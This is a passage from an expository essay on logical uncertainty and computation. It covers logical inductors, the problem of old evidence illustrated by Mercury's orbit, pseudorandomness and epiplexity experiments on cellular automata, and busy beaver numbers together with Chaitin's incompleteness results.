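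Exactly which gains count matters, because some shares will never pay out. Let $T_i$ be the trader's orders on day $i$ and $D_n$ the theorems published by day $n$. The criterion considers every world $W$, meaning every way of labelling sentences true or false, that agrees with $D_n$ and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". In each such world, the trader's holdings have some total value. The trader exploits the prices $P$ if the set of all these values,

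$$\left\{\, W\!\left(\textstyle\sum_{i \le n} T_i(P)\right) : n \ge 1,\ W \text{ agrees with } D_n \right\},$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no feasible trader can exploit. Ramsey and de Finetti wanted protection against every possible bookmaker. This criterion asks for protection only against bookmakers with limited time to think.

A market that simply paid a dollar whenever a proof appeared would only predict whether sentences are provable, as *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* points out. The difference shows up in some pairs of sentences where the axioms prove that at least one is true but cannot prove either one separately. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of each, at 20 and 30 cents. The trader has spent \$5, and the shares are worth at least \$10 in every remaining world, so the trader is ahead even though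 none of the shares will ever be redeemed.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet the criterion. The main obstacle is that the prices depend on what the traders do, and the traders respond to the prices. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader would buy it at 49 cents and sell it at 50, so no price would make the trader stop. The theory avoids this by requiring orders to change smoothly with prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between. The program merges more and more traders into a single large one and each day looks for prices at which that trader has almost nothing to gain.

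On day $n$ a feasible trader has enough time to compute the $n$th digit of pi, so the proof has to use digits that are much further out. Garrabrant and colleagues choose them with the Ackermann function, which gives the 3rd, 7th and 61st digits on the first three days, and on the fourth day a position so large that nobody could write it down in full. The prices of the sentences "this digit is a 7" approach 10 cents as the days go by. If the price stayed at 20 cents, a trader could sell a share every day and pay out a dollar on only about one in ten, for an average profit of 10 cents a share. If it stayed at 5 cents, a trader could profit by buying.

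The result depends on the unproved assumption that no feasible method can pick out positions where sevens are unusually common or rare. The assumption treats the digits as random to an observer with limited computing power. Epiplexity, which measures how much structure such an observer can learn, is based on the same idea.

A logical inductor also learns to assign high probability to theorems before anyone has proved them. Suppose that a slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but that no proof covers every input. Running the program proves this for any single input, though the run may take an enormously long time. As examples accumulate, the inductor becomes nearly certain by day $n$ that the $n$th output will be 0, 1 or 2, long before the run would finish. If it did not, a trader could profit by repeatedly buying the underpriced shares and waiting for the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues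 compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the rest.

The reasoner receives only the published theorems, which are logical facts that a copy of it with no outside input could derive for itself. So in principle a reasoner can form good expectations about mathematics, test them against calculations and improve them without external data. I think this is the best available answer to the objection that it makes no sense to be uncertain about what is already implied.

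In practice the program is unusable. To find one day's prices, it tries possible price lists until one works. With only 100 sentences, each priced to the nearest cent, there are more than $10^{200}$ lists. The guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, so they do not apply to any single digit, such as the quadrillionth, on a given day. The program also cannot choose which questions to spend computation on. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

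### Mercury's orbit and evidence everybody had

Logical facts can also change what people should believe about the world. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit did not match predictions. The point where the planet comes closest to the Sun shifts slowly from one orbit to the next. The pull of the other planets explains most of this shift, but not all of it. Later astronomers estimated the unexplained part at about 43 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Some astronomers searched for an unseen planet that might be the cause and found nothing.

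In November 1915 Albert Einstein worked out what his new theory of gravity, general relativity, implied for Mercury. In modern notation, the extra movement in each orbit is

$$\Delta\phi = \frac{6\pi G M}{c^2 a (1-e^2)},$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ the mass of the Sun, $c$ the speed of light, $a$ the average of the planet's greatest and least distances from the Sun, and $e$ a measure of how stretched its orbit is. For Mercury this comes to about 0.1035 arcseconds. The planet completes about 415 orbits in a century, and $415 \times 0.1035 \approx 43$. Physicists took this as strong support for the theory, although no astronomer had made a new observation.

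Einstein also did not know beforehand that the calculation would succeed. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso had done it for an earlier version of the theory and got only 18 arcseconds.

Standard probability theory has trouble with this episode. Let $T$ be the theory and $E$ the anomaly. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating credences on evidence,

$$\Pr(T \mid E) = \frac{\Pr(E \mid T)\,\Pr(T)}{\Pr(E)}.$$

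Everyone was already certain of $E$, so $\Pr(E)$ and $\Pr(E \mid T)$ both equal 1, and the formula leaves the credence in $T$ unchanged. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this difficulty in 1980, and Daniel Garber named it the problem of old evidence in a 1983 paper. Garber suggested that physicists learned a further fact $L$ in 1915, namely that the theory implies the known movement of Mercury. Learning $L$ could change their minds because they were not logically omniscient and so had not been certain of it from the start.

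Some invented numbers show how. Suppose a physicist had a credence of 0.1 in the theory before the derivation. If the theory is true, its prediction has to match the movement astronomers had measured, so $\Pr(L \mid T) = 1$. Suppose a false theory would match by luck one time in twenty. Then

$$\Pr(T \mid L) = \frac{0.1 \times 1}{0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 0.69.$$

If the answer had been 18 arcseconds again, the credence would have dropped to zero. Before the derivation, the physicist had no way to tell which result it would give.

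Eells found flaws in Garber's argument. Garber's account also doesn't easily explain why physicists today still count Mercury as evidence for relativity, since they learned long ago that the theory implies the 43 arcseconds. Logical induction doesn't clearly solve the problem either, as its inventors concede. But Garber's proposal does explain why opinions changed in November 1915, and it is hard to see what else could have changed them.

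The derivation did not violate the data processing inequality. Whether general relativity describes the world is a contingent fact, and the evidence came through telescopes. Without those observations, 43 arcseconds would have been an untested prediction. An ideal reasoner who had thought of the theory could have seen in 1859 that Le Verrier's figures favoured it, but everyone else needed the derivation before they could use those figures as evidence.

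### Whether the digit was known all along

A defender of Hempel can accept all of this and still say that the calculation only gives access to knowledge the reasoner already has. Floridi and D'Agostino compare premises, as Hempel sees them, to compressed springs, which release what they have stored without adding to it. Ludwig Wittgenstein similarly thought that a suitable notation would let us see by inspection that a conclusion follows. Decimal notation is suitable for a question about digits, since anyone can look up the quadrillionth digit of pi once somebody has written pi out that far.

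Comparing the calculation to looking something up is misleading, though. A person who owns an encyclopaedia can look up facts they have never read because the facts are printed in it. Before the record calculation, the formula and the rules of arithmetic already determined the 314-trillionth digit, so it was not new in the strictest of the three senses, but it was not stored in the server's memory or anywhere else.

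Someone who knows a digit of pi can tell it to a friend, bet on it at good odds or spot a mistake in another person's table. Someone who has only the formula can do none of these until they have used it to compute the digit. If a person cannot state something or act on it in any way, they hardly know it. The philosopher Michael Dummett pointed out that otherwise anyone who accepted the axioms of a theory would at once know all its theorems, and mathematics would just be a matter of writing them down, which he called nonsense.

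The objection is more convincing for easy questions. Most of us would say that an adult knows what 17 × 6 is, even if the answer takes a few seconds. No sharp line separates this from factoring 8,051, which takes a few minutes, or computing a distant digit of pi, which takes months. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has argued that any account of logical uncertainty has to include how much computation an answer requires, and the same seems true of knowledge.

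The same one-line formula determines digit number $10^{100}$ of pi, but every known method of finding that digit needs at least about $10^{100}$ steps, more than all the world's computers could carry out in the age of the universe. The claim that calculation only gives access to what we already know is very hard to defend here, because it implies that we already know this digit.

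## How information can grow for a limited observer: pseudorandom numbers and cellular automata

Calculating a digit of pi answers one question, but other calculations produce millions of bits that nobody with limited time could have predicted. Sometimes those bits form patterns that an observer can learn. These calculations hardly increase Shannon entropy or Kolmogorov complexity, because neither measure takes computing time into account. Researchers have therefore proposed measures of information for observers with limited time. Pseudorandom generators and cellular automata are good tests of these measures because both are short programs with complicated output.

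### Numbers that only look random

A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string that looks random. The machine-learning library JAX makes its random numbers by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. Anyone who knows the seed can reproduce the whole sequence.

Cryptographers have a precise standard for how random the output has to look. Suppose a generator $G$ turns a seed of $k$ bits into $n$ bits. A test $D$ is any program that reads a string and answers 1 or 0 in polynomial time. The generator meets the standard if, for every such test,

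$$\left|\Pr[D(G(s))=1]-\Pr[D(u)=1]\right| \le \varepsilon(k),$$

where $s$ is a random seed, $u$ is a string of $n$ truly random bits, and $\varepsilon(k)$ shrinks faster than $1/k$, $1/k^2$ or any other such fraction as the seed gets longer. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that this is equivalent to a statement about prediction: no fast program that has seen the output so far can guess the next bit noticeably better than a coin toss would.

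A pseudorandom generator that expands a 256-bit seed into a million bits has at most $2^{256}$ possible outputs, so the Shannon entropy of its output is at most 256 bits. An observer with unlimited time could test whether a given string came from the generator by running it on every seed. A truly random string would match one of the outputs with a probability of at most $2^{-999{,}744}$, so the test would almost never mistake a random string for a generated one. But trying every seed would take more than $10^{51}$ years, even at a billion billion seeds a second.

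### Usable information

Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed a measure of information for observers who cannot do such a search in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). Their motivating example is an encrypted message that says whether an army will attack at dawn or at dusk, which are equally likely. If the message is long and the key is short, only one key turns it into sensible orders, so an enemy with unlimited time could try every key and learn the plan. The message therefore carries 1 bit of mutual information about the plan, even though it is useless to an enemy who cannot break the cipher.

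Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of prediction methods that an observer is able to use. Each method $f$ takes an input and assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes. The uncertainty that remains is the average surprise under the best available method:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\min_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\left[\log_2\frac{1}{f[X](Y)}\right].$$

$H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the same quantity when the methods get no input. The usable information, or V-information, that $X$ holds about $Y$ is how much the uncertainty falls when the methods get $X$ as input, which is $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ minus $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$.

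For the enemy who cannot break the cipher, both terms are 1 bit, so the message holds no usable information. If a spy then supplies the decrypted text, the second term drops to zero and the usable information rises to 1 bit. Decryption is a computation on the message, so processing has increased the usable information. Processing cannot increase mutual information, by the data processing inequality. Usable information equals mutual information when $\mathcal V$ contains every possible method.

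*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that the amount of usable information also depends on which variable is used to predict the other. A fast program can quickly multiply two large primes. As far as anyone knows, it can learn almost nothing about the primes from their product, although the mutual information is the same in both directions.

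The measure does not count the effort of finding the best method. If an army uses one key all year, the set of all fast programs includes one with that key built in. By this measure, the encrypted orders are therefore fully usable, even to an enemy who doesn't know the key. Finzi and colleagues make this criticism in general terms. They add that usable information measures only how unpredictable the data are, not how much there is to learn from them.

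### Separating structure from noise

Two older measures are meant to capture what is interesting about a string rather than the length of its description. In 1988 Charles Bennett defined the logical depth of a string as the number of steps that a nearly shortest program needs to produce it. A long row of zeros is shallow because its short program finishes quickly. A random string is also shallow because its shortest program contains the string and just prints it. The first trillion digits of pi are much deeper because the short program that produces them has to run for a long time.

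In the same year, Moshe Koppel defined the sophistication of a string. A nearly shortest description of the string can be split into a program that captures the string's regularities and data that supply the rest. Sophistication is the length of the shortest program that can be used in such a description. It is close to zero for a random string, which has no regularities to capture.

Both definitions allow unlimited time to find the short description, so a million pseudorandom bits count as simple. Koppel's measure is also hard to apply, because a theorem of Gregory Chaitin implies that nobody can prove that a particular string has a sophistication above a certain constant, often no more than a few thousand bits. Finzi and colleagues show that adding a time limit to Koppel's definition in the obvious way makes it useless. The same short program, which runs whatever code it receives and stops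 when a timer runs out, could then be used to describe every string. The regularities would all be in the data given to that program, so every string would have about the same tiny sophistication.

Epiplexity is their alternative. It starts from a random variable $X$, usually an entire data set, and considers programs that can assign a probability to any possible value of $X$ within a time limit $T$. The best program $P^\star$ is the one that minimises the length of a description in two parts:

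$$|P|+\mathbb E\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

The term $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data given the program. The epiplexity $S_T(X)$ is the length of the best program, $|P^\star|$. The time-bounded entropy $H_T(X)$ is the second term for that program, $\mathbb E[\log_2 1/P^\star(X)]$, and it measures what still looks random.

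Suppose the data are 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. A program that assigns heads a probability of 50% might be 20 bits long, and encoding the tosses with it would take another 1,000 bits, for a total of 1,020. A program that assigns heads a probability of 90% might be 30 bits long, but encoding the tosses would take only 469 bits on average, for a total of 499. If no other program has a lower total, the epiplexity is the 30 bits for the program, and the time-bounded entropy is the 469 bits for the tosses.

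Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate the two parts from the training. A network's loss is its average surprise, in bits, at the next piece of data. If $P_i$ is the network after $i$ steps, $Z_i$ the data it sees next and $P_M$ the finished network, their simpler estimate of the program's length is

$$|P|\approx\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)}-\log_2\frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\right).$$

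This estimate is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. With random data, the loss never falls, so the area is zero. With very simple data, the loss drops almost at once, so the area is small. The area is large when the network keeps improving for a long time. For instance, if the loss averages 0.7 bits per symbol over 100 million symbols and ends at 0.6, the estimate is 10 million bits.

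This estimate is not rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another, and the difference need not be an upper bound on anything. Finzi and colleagues therefore also use a slower method, in which a student network trains on examples written by a teacher network. They add up how far apart the two networks' predictions are at each step, which gives the length of an actual code for the student. The simpler estimate is usually several times larger, though the two mostly rank data sets in the same order. Both methods count training time, which the formal definition does not fully do, because it assumes the best program is available however hard it is to find.

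### What the theorem about generators says

For pseudorandom generators, no training is necessary, because Finzi and colleagues prove the result. Let $U_k$ be a random seed of $k$ bits. For observers limited to polynomial time,

$$n-2-n\varepsilon(k)<H_{\text{Poly}}(G(U_k))\le n+c,$$

$$S_{\text{Poly}}(G(U_k))\le c+n\varepsilon(k),$$

where $c$ is a constant. In the example with the 256-bit seed, the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits, and the epiplexity is close to the length of a trivial program that treats every string as equally likely. (Strictly, the theorem is about what happens as seeds get longer, so for any fixed seed length these figures are only a guide.)

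The proof turns any successful predictor into a test. Suppose a fast program $P$ saves at least $t$ bits on a string, meaning that it gives the string a probability of at least $2^{-(n-t)}$. Probabilities add up to 1, so $P$ can do this for at most $2^{n-t}$ of the $2^n$ strings, and a truly random string is one of them with probability at most $2^{-t}$. If the generator's outputs were among them noticeably more often, a fast test could tell those outputs from random strings, and the generator would fail the standard. So the chance of saving at least $t$ bits on the generator's output is at most $2^{-t}+\varepsilon(k)$. Adding this up for every $t$ from 1 to $n$ gives an average saving of at most $1+n\varepsilon(k)$ bits, slightly better than the theorem requires. The epiplexity must be small because epiplexity and entropy together never exceed $n+c$, and the entropy alone is close to that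 limit.

It matters that the seed is random. The generator with the right seed written into it is a short, fast program for any particular output, so even the output's time-limited Kolmogorov complexity is only about $k$ bits. But someone who sees the output and not the seed has no feasible way to find that program.

The theorem would apply to nothing if no generator met the standard, and nobody has proved that one does. Such generators exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which a fast program can compute but no fast program can reverse, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes is a well-known candidate. A proof that one-way functions exist would also prove the belief mentioned earlier, that some logical problems have no feasible general method. Most cryptographers accept the assumption that one-way functions exist, and much of the internet's security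 depends on it.

Given the assumption, a deterministic program can turn a seed with about $k$ bits of time-bounded entropy into a string with about $n$ bits. The increase is real, but time-bounded entropy measures what an observer cannot predict, so the observer receives $n$ bits that look like noise and learns almost nothing from them. To supply knowledge in this framework, computation has to raise the epiplexity.

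### Patterns from an eight-bit rule

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each either on or off. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. A rule assigns a new value to each of the eight possible combinations of three cells, so it takes 8 bits to write down, and there are 256 possible rules.

Finzi and colleagues tested rules 15, 30 and 54 on rows of 64 cells. They first ran each rule for 1,000 steps from a random start, to get past the untypical early behaviour. They then trained neural networks to predict, from the current row, the row 48 steps later. The networks were transformers, the design behind most language models, with one to nine layers. The estimates are for 100 million symbols of output.

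| Rule | How a cell changes | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value | falls quickly, then levels off | low | low |
| 30 | copies its left neighbour if it and its right neighbour are both off, and otherwise takes the opposite | makes no progress | high | low |
| 54 | switches if at least one neighbour is on | keeps falling slowly | medium | high |

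The starting row determines the later row under all three rules, so the Shannon entropy of the answer, given the question, is zero. The results differ because how much a network can work out in the time allowed depends on the rule. Under rule 15, the pattern moves one place to the right at each step, and on cells turn off while off cells turn on. After 48 steps these reversals have cancelled out, so the network only has to learn that the pattern has moved 48 places. Under rule 30, the networks learned nothing, much as with a pseudorandom generator.

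Rule 54 produces gliders, small patterns that travel along the row and interact when they collide. A glider moves at a steady speed, so an observer who recognises one can work out where it will be after 48 steps with a single multiplication. To predict the result of a collision, the observer also needs to know which gliders meet and what comes out. The rule contains none of this, since it only defines how a cell changes based on itself and its neighbours. An observer with enough time can ignore gliders and apply the rule 48 times, but one with less time can predict better by learning about them, which takes a longer program.

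The best-known example is Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. This rule produces blocks that stay still, oscillators, gliders and "guns" that fire gliders forever. Finzi and colleagues expect the number of such patterns worth knowing to grow with the size of the board but have not proved it.

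They also tested whether more computing power makes the patterns unnecessary. They ran rule 54 for 64 steps and compared two kinds of network. One predicted the final row directly, and the other wrote out 16 rows along the way, each four steps after the last. With little computing power, the direct network did better, and its epiplexity at first rose as the computing budget grew. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step network did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. The researchers think this network had learned to apply the rule itself, which takes only a short program. Writing out two, four or eight rows gave no advantage.

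In another experiment, the networks had to learn a skill that the generating program did not have. Finzi and colleagues took rows of 32 cells, applied rule 30 four times and hid up to five cells of the starting row from the network. A program that has the whole row can easily produce the data, but to predict the data as well as possible, the network has to infer the hidden cells from the parts of the answer it has already seen. The epiplexity rose with the number of hidden cells, and the computing power the network needed grew exponentially. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has described a similar difference in murder mysteries, where a reader has to solve the crime to predict the name of a murderer the author can choose in advance.

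### How much of the gain is proved

The theorems about structure are much weaker than those about randomness. If one-way functions exist, some $n$-bit random variables have epiplexity of at least a constant times $\log n$. For a billion bits, the logarithm is about 30. Finzi and colleagues call this a very modest amount and note that natural data seem to contain far more. Their counting argument shows that such variables exist but does not identify a particular example.

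The theorem also does not show that a short program can create structure. In the proof, the data come from a generator with a fixed secret key of $m$ bits written into it, and the theorem proves only that the observer's best program must be longer than about $\log m$ bits. This bound is far smaller than the length of the key, so whatever structure the observer has to learn could have been in the generator from the start. Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no fixed limit on how much longer the observer's best program can be than the program that made the data, but they have not proved this.

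The evidence for large gains therefore comes from the experiments, where the estimates depend on using transformers and on how well the researchers tuned them. A very different program with a much shorter description might predict rule 54 within the same time limit. The sudden drop in the step-by-step experiment shows how much can change when a better method becomes feasible. Still, the difference between rules 30 and 54 is large and fits what people had already seen in the patterns, so the measurement method alone is unlikely to explain it.

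Whether the structure is useful is a separate question. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of online chess games, with either the moves or the final position given first. The order makes no difference to the Shannon entropy. When the position came first, the network had to infer moves that could have led to it, and the measured epiplexity was higher. After further training, both groups of networks were about equally good at chess puzzles, but the position-first networks were significantly better at judging which side was ahead. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) reports that higher epiplexity predicted better results on later tasks, for both natural text and model-generated data.

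Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, shows how such a link can fail. Li built two artificial data sets. The first had an elaborate background pattern, and the clue that mattered for the later task appeared in only 10% of examples. The second had a simpler background, and the clue appeared in 95%. A score for total learned structure ranked the first data set higher in all three runs, but in two of them the network trained on the second did better at the task when the background changed.

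However, Li's score mainly rewards a low final loss rather than measuring epiplexity. A data set of all zeros would score very well despite having almost no epiplexity, so the experiment is weak evidence against epiplexity. Li's more general point is sound, since a network can learn a great deal that has nothing to do with a given task, as Finzi and colleagues also say.

### Whether anything was created

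A critic can say that the increase comes from changing the definition of information. *Data Checklist* (2024) takes this view of usable information, arguing that processing a data set can raise the measure without violating the data processing inequality because it can "only make existing information more usable". Finzi and colleagues do not claim to violate the inequality either. They say that what AlphaZero or a mathematician produces is not information in Shannon's or Kolmogorov's sense, and that those theories give strange results about it because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power.

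The two sides disagree mainly about what "create" means. The state of a cellular automaton after 48 steps is not new in the strictest of the three senses, because the rule and the starting row determine it. But knowledge of how its gliders collide can still be new to the observer, and it was new to humanity when somebody first worked it out.

A different objection is that information enters through the choice of procedure. The blogger lydianottingham, who says she is not trained in the field, raises it against claims that processing can increase usable information. In one published example, subtracting the true average from some counts makes them more useful, but an observer who did not know the average could not have chosen that step. Similarly, trying every key on an encrypted message produces a lot of gibberish, and only someone who knows the language can pick out the right text.

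This is a good objection to the decryption example, and it is why the inequality for Kolmogorov complexity includes a term for the length of the procedure. The objection has less force against cellular automata, because rule 54 takes only 8 bits to write down. People chose it from 256 rules, partly because they knew it was interesting, but that choice cannot account for everything a network learns about gliders.

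The observer's ignorance of the rule might still explain some of the gain. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, points out that an observer can learn a lot from a simulator's output alone, and that the epiplexity can collapse once the observer also has the simulator's code. For an automaton, whether it collapses depends on how many steps the observer has time to run. With enough time, an observer who has the rule needs nothing else to predict where the pattern is going, but otherwise the observer still has to learn about the gliders.

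## What no computation from fixed axioms can reach: the busy beaver numbers

An observer who has the rule of a cellular automaton can work out any later state given enough time, but some other logical facts can't be worked out in any amount of time. The best-known examples are the busy beaver numbers, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962.

The busy beaver numbers are defined using Turing machines, which are very simple imaginary computers. A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a small number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, or an instruction to halt. The nth busy beaver number, BB(n), is the largest number of steps that a machine with n states can take before halting, if it starts on a tape of zeros.

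### From one state to five

A one-state machine starts in state A and reads a 0. If its rule for that case is to halt, it stops after one step, since the halting step counts. Otherwise it moves to another cell that holds a 0, still in state A, and repeats the same move forever. So BB(1) = 1.

With two states, the best machine has this table:

| State | On reading 0 | On reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
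| B | write 1, move left, go to A | halt |

If we number the starting cell 0, with negative numbers to its left, the run goes like this:

| Step | State | Cell | Symbol read | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0 | write 1, move right |
| 2 | B | 1 | 0 | write 1, move left |
| 3 | A | 0 | 1 | write 1, move left |
| 4 | B | −1 | 0 | write 1, move left |
| 5 | A | −2 | 0 | write 1, move right |
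| 6 | B | −1 | 1 | halt |

This run shows only that BB(2) is at least 6. There are $9^4 = 6{,}561$ possible two-state tables, and a proof that BB(2) = 6 has to show that each of the others either halts within six steps or never halts. Running a machine can show that it halts, but proving that it never halts takes an argument.

Later values took much longer to find. BB(3) is 21 and BB(4) is 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. A year later Allen Brady, who had proved the value of BB(4), predicted that nobody would ever prove this was the maximum for five states.

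*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration proved him wrong. The computer scientist Tristan Stérin set up the collaboration's website in 2022. Most contributors had no academic affiliation, and some were anonymous. In the spring of 2024, a contributor called mxdys released a complete proof, written for the proof checker Coq.

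The proof covers 181,385,789 machines, after leaving out duplicates and tables that differ only in entries the machine never uses. Programs called deciders handle nearly all of them. A typical decider looks for a set of tape configurations that includes the starting one but no halting one, and that the machine cannot leave. If such a set exists, the machine runs forever. No decider worked on the last thirteen machines, so contributors had to write a separate proof for each. One of these machines settles into a repeating loop only after more than $5.41 \times 10^{51}$ steps.

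Nobody knew that BB(5) = 47,176,870 until 2024, although the definition of a Turing machine had determined the value since 1962 and finding it required no measurements.

### Six states

The value of BB(6) is unknown. Write $10\uparrow\uparrow k$ for a tower of $k$ tens, each the exponent of the one below, so that $10\uparrow\uparrow 3 = 10^{10^{10}}$. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, mxdys found a machine in June 2025 showing that

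$$BB(6) > 10\uparrow\uparrow 10\uparrow\uparrow 10\uparrow\uparrow 8.1.$$

This is a tower of tens whose height is a second tower of tens, and the height of that second tower is a third tower, about eight tens high. Quanta Magazine (2025) points out that even the much smaller bound of 2022 has more digits than the universe has atoms. No computer could run such a machine step by step, so researchers prove rules that let a simulator skip enormous numbers of steps at once.

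On 30 October 2026, 608 six-state machines remained undecided, counting equivalent machines as one, down from 797 a month earlier. BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin, *TMBR* (2026), describes the growing use of AI solvers as a large factor in the recent progress.

Some of the remaining machines look extremely hard to settle. One, called Antihydra, follows a sequence that starts with 8, where each number is 3/2 times the previous one, rounded down to a whole number. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Antihydra halts if and only if, at some point, the sequence has included more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up like heads and tails, the chance that this will ever happen is less than one in $10^{224{,}000{,}000}$, given how far people have already checked. Nobody has proved that Antihydra never halts, and the Collatz conjecture, a famous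 open problem, involves a similar rule.

Computation has also produced more of these puzzles. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models. The system looks for patterns in a machine's run, conjectures rules that summarise them, and proves the rules in the formal language Lean. It found exact arithmetical descriptions of eleven undecided six-state machines that had no earlier published analysis. Each description turns the question of whether the machine halts into a question about numbers, and all eleven questions remain open.

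### Why no program can compute every value

No program can compute BB(n) for every n. If one could, it could also decide whether any given machine halts, by running the machine for BB(n) steps. A machine still running after that would never stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every machine. If such a program existed, we could use it to build a program D that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program would halt when given its own text. D then runs forever if the program would halt, and halts if it wouldn't. Given its own text, D would halt if and only if it did not halt, which is impossible.

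A program can nevertheless reach the correct value of BB(n) without anyone knowing that it has. It runs all the n-state machines in parallel and records the longest run that has ended so far. Because there are finitely many machines, all those that ever halt will have done so by some point, and from then on the record equals BB(n). No general method can determine when that point has been reached.

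Axioms can't close this gap completely. Kurt Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem in 1931. In its usual modern form, it applies to any consistent axiom system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Every such system leaves some statement of arithmetic that it can neither prove nor disprove. By his second theorem, no such system can prove its own consistency.

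The usual system is ZFC, a short list of axioms about sets from which nearly all ordinary mathematics follows. To find a busy beaver number that ZFC cannot settle, we can build a Turing machine that lists every proof in ZFC and halts if it finds a contradiction. Suppose this machine has n states and ZFC proves that BB(n) equals some number b. If ZFC is consistent, the machine is still running after b steps, and ZFC can prove that too. Together, these two proofs show that the machine never halts, and therefore that ZFC is consistent. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so it cannot prove the value of BB(n).

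*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) gave the first explicit machine of roughly this kind, with 7,910 states. Others gradually shrank it, reaching 432 states in August 2025. In October 2026 the record fell four times in eleven days, partly with help from ChatGPT and Claude. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the smallest n for which anyone had shown that ZFC cannot settle BB(n) was 215 as of 5 November 2026, a record Vladimir Reshetnikov set on 21 October.

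The figure of 215 depends on how compactly people can write the program, and the true limit could be much lower. Aaronson once conjectured that ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice, which makes no difference here) cannot prove the value of BB(20). After the 2025 bound on BB(6), he wondered in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* whether the limit might be 7, 8 or 9.

### Chaitin's theorem

Gregory Chaitin found another limit in the 1970s. It concerns the Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$, the length of its shortest program. Take any consistent axiom system $T$ that includes basic arithmetic and whose theorems a program can list. Then there is a number $L$ such that $T$ cannot prove

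$$K(x) > L$$

for any particular string $x$. Yet the statement is true of all but finitely many strings, because there are fewer than $2^{L+1}$ programs of at most $L$ bits.

The proof uses a program that goes through the theorems of $T$ until it finds one of the form "$K(x) > L$", then prints that $x$ and stops. The program contains the axioms, a proof checker and the number $L$. Suppose everything except $L$ takes 10,000 bits, and choose $L = 10{,}020$, which takes another 14 bits to write. The whole program is 10,014 bits long. If $T$ proved that some string had a complexity above 10,020, the program would find such a theorem and print the string in it. That string would have a program of only 10,014 bits, so the theorem would be false. $T$ could also prove the theorem false by checking the program's run step by step, so $T$ would be inconsistent.

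Chaitin also defined a number that is even harder to pin down. Imagine choosing a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, in a programming language where no complete program is the beginning of another. The halting probability is the chance that the program eventually stops:

$$\Omega = \sum_{p \text{ halts}} 2^{-|p|},$$

where $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. The first $n$ binary digits of $\Omega$ are enough to decide which programs of up to $n$ bits halt. Suppose that $\Omega$ begins 0.101, which means it lies between 0.625 and 0.75. We run all programs side by side and add $2^{-|p|}$ to a total whenever one halts. Once the total reaches 0.625, no unfinished program of three bits or fewer can ever halt, because it would add at least 0.125 and push the total to 0.75.

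A few thousand digits of $\Omega$ would therefore settle many famous open problems, though the calculation would take impractically long. But any axiom system that proves only truths can determine only finitely many of the digits of $\Omega$.

Chaitin concluded that theorems cannot contain more information than the axioms they come from. He compared information to weight, saying that ten pounds of axioms cannot yield a twenty-pound theorem. On this view, incompleteness is normal, because a fixed set of axioms holds only a finite amount of the unlimited information in mathematics.

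The logicians Michiel van Lambalgen (1989) and Panu Raatikainen (1998) objected that the theorem does not support this reading. Taken literally, the claim about weight is false, because ZFC proves "$x = x$" for every string $x$, including strings far more complex than ZFC itself. Chaitin's theorem limits only what a system can prove about complexity.

$L$ also doesn't measure how strong a system is. Raatikainen showed that changing the programming language used to define complexity can make $L$ very small or very large for the same axioms. How many digits of $\Omega$ a system can determine also depends on the language. Cristian Calude and colleagues worked out the first 64 for one language in 2002, but Robert Solovay had already constructed another for which ZFC cannot determine even one. The length of the axioms is also a poor guide to what they can prove. Adding "ZFC is consistent" to ZFC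 takes very few extra bits, but the new system can prove that the 215-state machine never halts.
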